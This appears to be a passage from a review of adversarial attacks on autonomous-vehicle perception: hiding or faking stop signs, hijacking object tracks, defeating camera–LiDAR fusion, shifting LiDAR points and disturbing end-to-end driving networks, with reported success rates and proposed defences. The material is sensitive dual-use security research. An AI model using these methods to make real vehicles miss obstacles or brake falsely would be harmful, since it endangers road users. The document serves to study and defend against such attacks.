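Wang, Xie and colleagues informed all four manufacturers and agreed not to reveal which cars they had tested. Ma and colleagues informed self-driving companies about *ControlLoc* before publication. Neither paper reports a fix.

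### A memory that lasts until the car passes the sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that the cars stored signs in memory after detecting them only briefly. To test this, they displayed a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking usually keeps an undetected object for three seconds at most.

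With this kind of memory, an attacker has to hide the sign throughout the approach, because one short detection is enough for the car to remember it. Let $d$ be the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, $v$ its speed and $t$ the time it needs to memorise a sign. The approach then consists of $m = d/(vt)$ stretches. If the attack works in stretch $j$ with probability $f_j$, the chances of hiding a real sign or making a false one appear are

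$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j).$$

If an attack has a 50% chance of success in each of five stretches, hiding works 3% of the time and a false sign appears 97% of the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues applied this model to the three hiding methods, using detectors that the attacker knew completely. The methods' average success rates fell from 57%, 87% and 48% to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%, respectively.

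Under the same model, the road tests also seem to have favoured the cars, because they drove at only 5 mph for safety. A car that can see a sign from 30 metres away and needs one second to memorise it has about 13 chances at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. An attack that works in 90% of these one-second stretches would hide the sign 24% of the time at 5 mph and 79% of the time at 30 mph. The real difference is probably smaller, because successes and failures tend to come in runs.

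Memory can't explain all the failed attacks, though, because the one car without it resisted all six patterns. The only car that was fooled had memory. The patterns probably also failed because the cars' detectors differed from the public ones.

That second explanation matters more for vehicle tracking, because *ControlLoc* also needs full knowledge of the detector. Memory that works for stop signs is less suited to vehicles, because vehicles move and a tracker has to delete their old tracks. A longer memory would also preserve the false position created by hijacking, which moves a track instead of erasing it. The sign tests provide almost no evidence about identity transfer, which doesn't depend on fooling the detector.

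### Whether a detection error makes the car fail

In simulation, the published stop-sign attacks never made the car cross the stop line, but the versions redesigned by Wang, Luo and colleagues often did. The redesign was based on how a sign grows in the image as the car approaches. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = fL/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a given size is proportional to $1/s^2$. The sign is therefore small and distant in far more frames than it is large and close, but earlier attackers had trained their patterns equally on all sizes.

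Wang, Luo and colleagues trained on a realistic mix of sizes and left out distances at which the car could no longer stop in time. The first change alone raised the violation rate by about 20 percentage points on average, the second alone by about 28, and both together by about 70.

The original result of zero violations also depended on how the car brakes. In a further test at 35 mph, they used the tracking settings of two open-source driving systems and compared one of the old attacks with its redesigned version:

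| Tracker settings | Braking | Old attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (H = 4, R = 6) | 3.4 m/s² | 20% | 100% |
| Apollo (H = 4, R = 6) | 6.0 m/s² | 0% | 100% |
| Autoware (H = 3, R = 5) | 3.4 m/s² | 50% | 100% |
| Autoware (H = 3, R = 5) | 6.0 m/s² | 0% | 90% |

A car at 35 mph needs 20 metres to stop when it brakes hard and 36 metres when it brakes gently. The old attack hid the sign in every frame beyond 35 metres but in only 12% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, so a car that brakes gently could detect the sign too late to stop. But the detector also found an unaltered sign in only 25% of frames between 35 and 40 metres, so some violations might have happened without an attack.

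The gap between detection errors and accidents was smaller for pedestrians. An older T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and the redesigned version raised this to 82%. The published comparison doesn't include ordinary clothes.

### When LiDAR can correct the camera

A patch on a monitor changes what the camera sees but not the car's shape, so LiDAR still measures the car's position correctly. Whether that measurement helps depends on how the system combines its sensors.

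In late fusion, each sensor produces its own list of objects, and the system merges the lists. Suppose a hijacked camera track places a car one metre too far to the left, while the LiDAR track is correct. A simple system might average the two positions, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. If the designer assumes a typical error of 0.3 metres for the camera and 0.1 metres for LiDAR, the camera gets a tenth of the weight and the merged position is off by 10 centimetres. If the assumed errors are reversed, the merged position is off by 90 centimetres.

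Once the camera track has moved further away, the system may treat the two as separate objects. It then needs a rule for objects that only one sensor reports:

| The system keeps an object if | Move-in attack (false obstacle) | Move-out attack (hidden obstacle) |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports it | Car brakes for nothing | LiDAR still shows the obstacle |
| Both sensors report it | System drops the false obstacle | System drops the real obstacle |
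| The camera reports it | Car brakes for nothing | System drops the real obstacle |
| LiDAR reports it | System drops the false obstacle | LiDAR still shows the obstacle |

Ma and colleagues tested late fusion by injecting false camera tracks into the same simulation they had used for Apollo without fusion. With the camera as the main sensor, hijacking caused a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop in 76.8% of runs, compared with 77.5% without fusion, so the second sensor gave practically no protection. With LiDAR as the main sensor, the system could often correct the error, but they do not report how often.

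In early fusion, the network merges camera and LiDAR features before it produces any bounding boxes. This lets it use weak evidence from both sensors, but leaves no separate LiDAR track to check the camera against. Ma and colleagues cite *Fusion is Not Enough*, a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues, as showing that attacks on the camera alone can seriously degrade such networks. Ma and colleagues expect their method to be useful against these networks but haven't tried it.

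An attacker could also target both the camera and the LiDAR. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, lists at least five studies of attacks on camera–LiDAR systems. Fusion helps most when one sensor remains reliable and the system gives it enough weight. Cars that rely mainly on cameras don't have this protection, and Ma and colleagues name Tesla and openpilot as examples of such camera-based systems.

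### Attacks on LiDAR tracking

LiDAR trackers use clouds of measured points, so an attacker who can shift those points can mislead the tracker. In *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR Point Cloud Tracking Against Adversarial Attack*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four networks that each track a single object in 3D. One of them, M2Track, estimates how far an object has moved between two successive point clouds. The attack shifts the points so that this estimate is wrong by the object's full width, length and height.

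The table shows tracking scores for cars with two of the networks. The score combines the share of frames in which the overlap between the predicted and real boxes exceeds a threshold, over a range of thresholds. Higher scores are better.

| How the attacker shifts the points | STNet, KITTI | M2Track, KITTI | STNet, nuScenes | M2Track, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 67.3% | 67.5% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
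| In random directions | 65.2% | 66.0% | 39.1% | 55.5% |
| With full knowledge of the tracker | 21.4% | 6.6% | 38.9% | 12.5% |
| Using a pattern made for another tracker | 61.5% | 53.6% | 39.6% | 53.6% |

M2Track almost completely lost its targets when the attacker knew the network, but the attack transferred poorly between networks. On nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with a coarser LiDAR, the transferred attack harmed STNet slightly less than random shifts did. Tian and colleagues think networks trained on sparser points learn to tolerate small displacements. An older transfer method did more damage, reducing M2Track's score on KITTI to 38.4%, but it distorted the point cloud more visibly.

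All of these attacks edited recorded data. On a road, the attacker would have to shift many individual laser measurements on a moving car by small, exact amounts. The networks also track only one object, so the results don't show how a car's multi-object tracker would respond.

*Robustifying 3D Perception via Least-Squares Graphs for Multi-Agent Object Tracking* (Lalos, 2025) proposes a defence for multi-object tracking in which nearby vehicles share their LiDAR detections. The method combines the boxes from all vehicles, corrects them against one another and matches them to tracks. On recordings from real vehicles, it outperformed other trackers by up to 23.3% under adversarial noise. However, it needs other equipped vehicles nearby and would have to cope with any that shared false boxes.

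### Driving networks trained end to end

Some newer driving systems train perception, forecasting and planning together as one network. UniAD, a widely studied example, still has distinct internal parts for tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning, while VAD has no such clear divisions.

A network can track objects internally with track queries, the vectors that Bouzidi and colleagues attacked, instead of using a fixed overlap rule to match boxes to cars. In each frame, it processes the track queries together with fresh vectors for detecting new objects. Each vector receives information from the others and from the image, so a fresh vector can reflect that a track query already represents a particular car. The network then updates the track queries for the objects it is following and passes them to the next frame.

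This kind of memory can cause problems even without an attacker. *MomADv2* (2026) points out that stored history can conflict with the car's current plan when the scene or the driving command changes. To address this, it keeps only the reliable parts of that history.

Recent attacks on end-to-end systems mostly target the driving output. *UniAda* (2026) applies one faint pattern to all images to disturb both steering and acceleration. On three driving networks, it increased the steering error by 2.9 to 8.6 degrees more than the closest earlier method. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents another attack meant to go unnoticed by people. The movement of other vehicles alone can also degrade driving. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), UniAD and VAD drove well in ordinary simulated traffic but markedly worse when surrounding vehicles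 behaved adversarially. A worse driving score doesn't show whether the network lost track of a vehicle or tracked it correctly and planned badly. The attacks by Bouzidi and colleagues test the internal memory more directly, but on videos of pedestrians.

Defending these networks can make them worse at ordinary driving. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) added disturbances to the modules of UniAD and VAD during training, including UniAD's tracking module. This reduced VAD's error under six kinds of attack by only 2–8%, while its error without an attack rose by 48%, from 0.73 to 1.08.

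Consistency checks are also harder to apply to end-to-end systems, because many need bounding boxes or class scores that these systems may not provide. *AD²* (2026) therefore proposes a detector that looks for inconsistencies in space and time without using such intermediate results. According to the paper, research on attacks against end-to-end systems with several kinds of sensor, and on detecting those attacks, is still limited.
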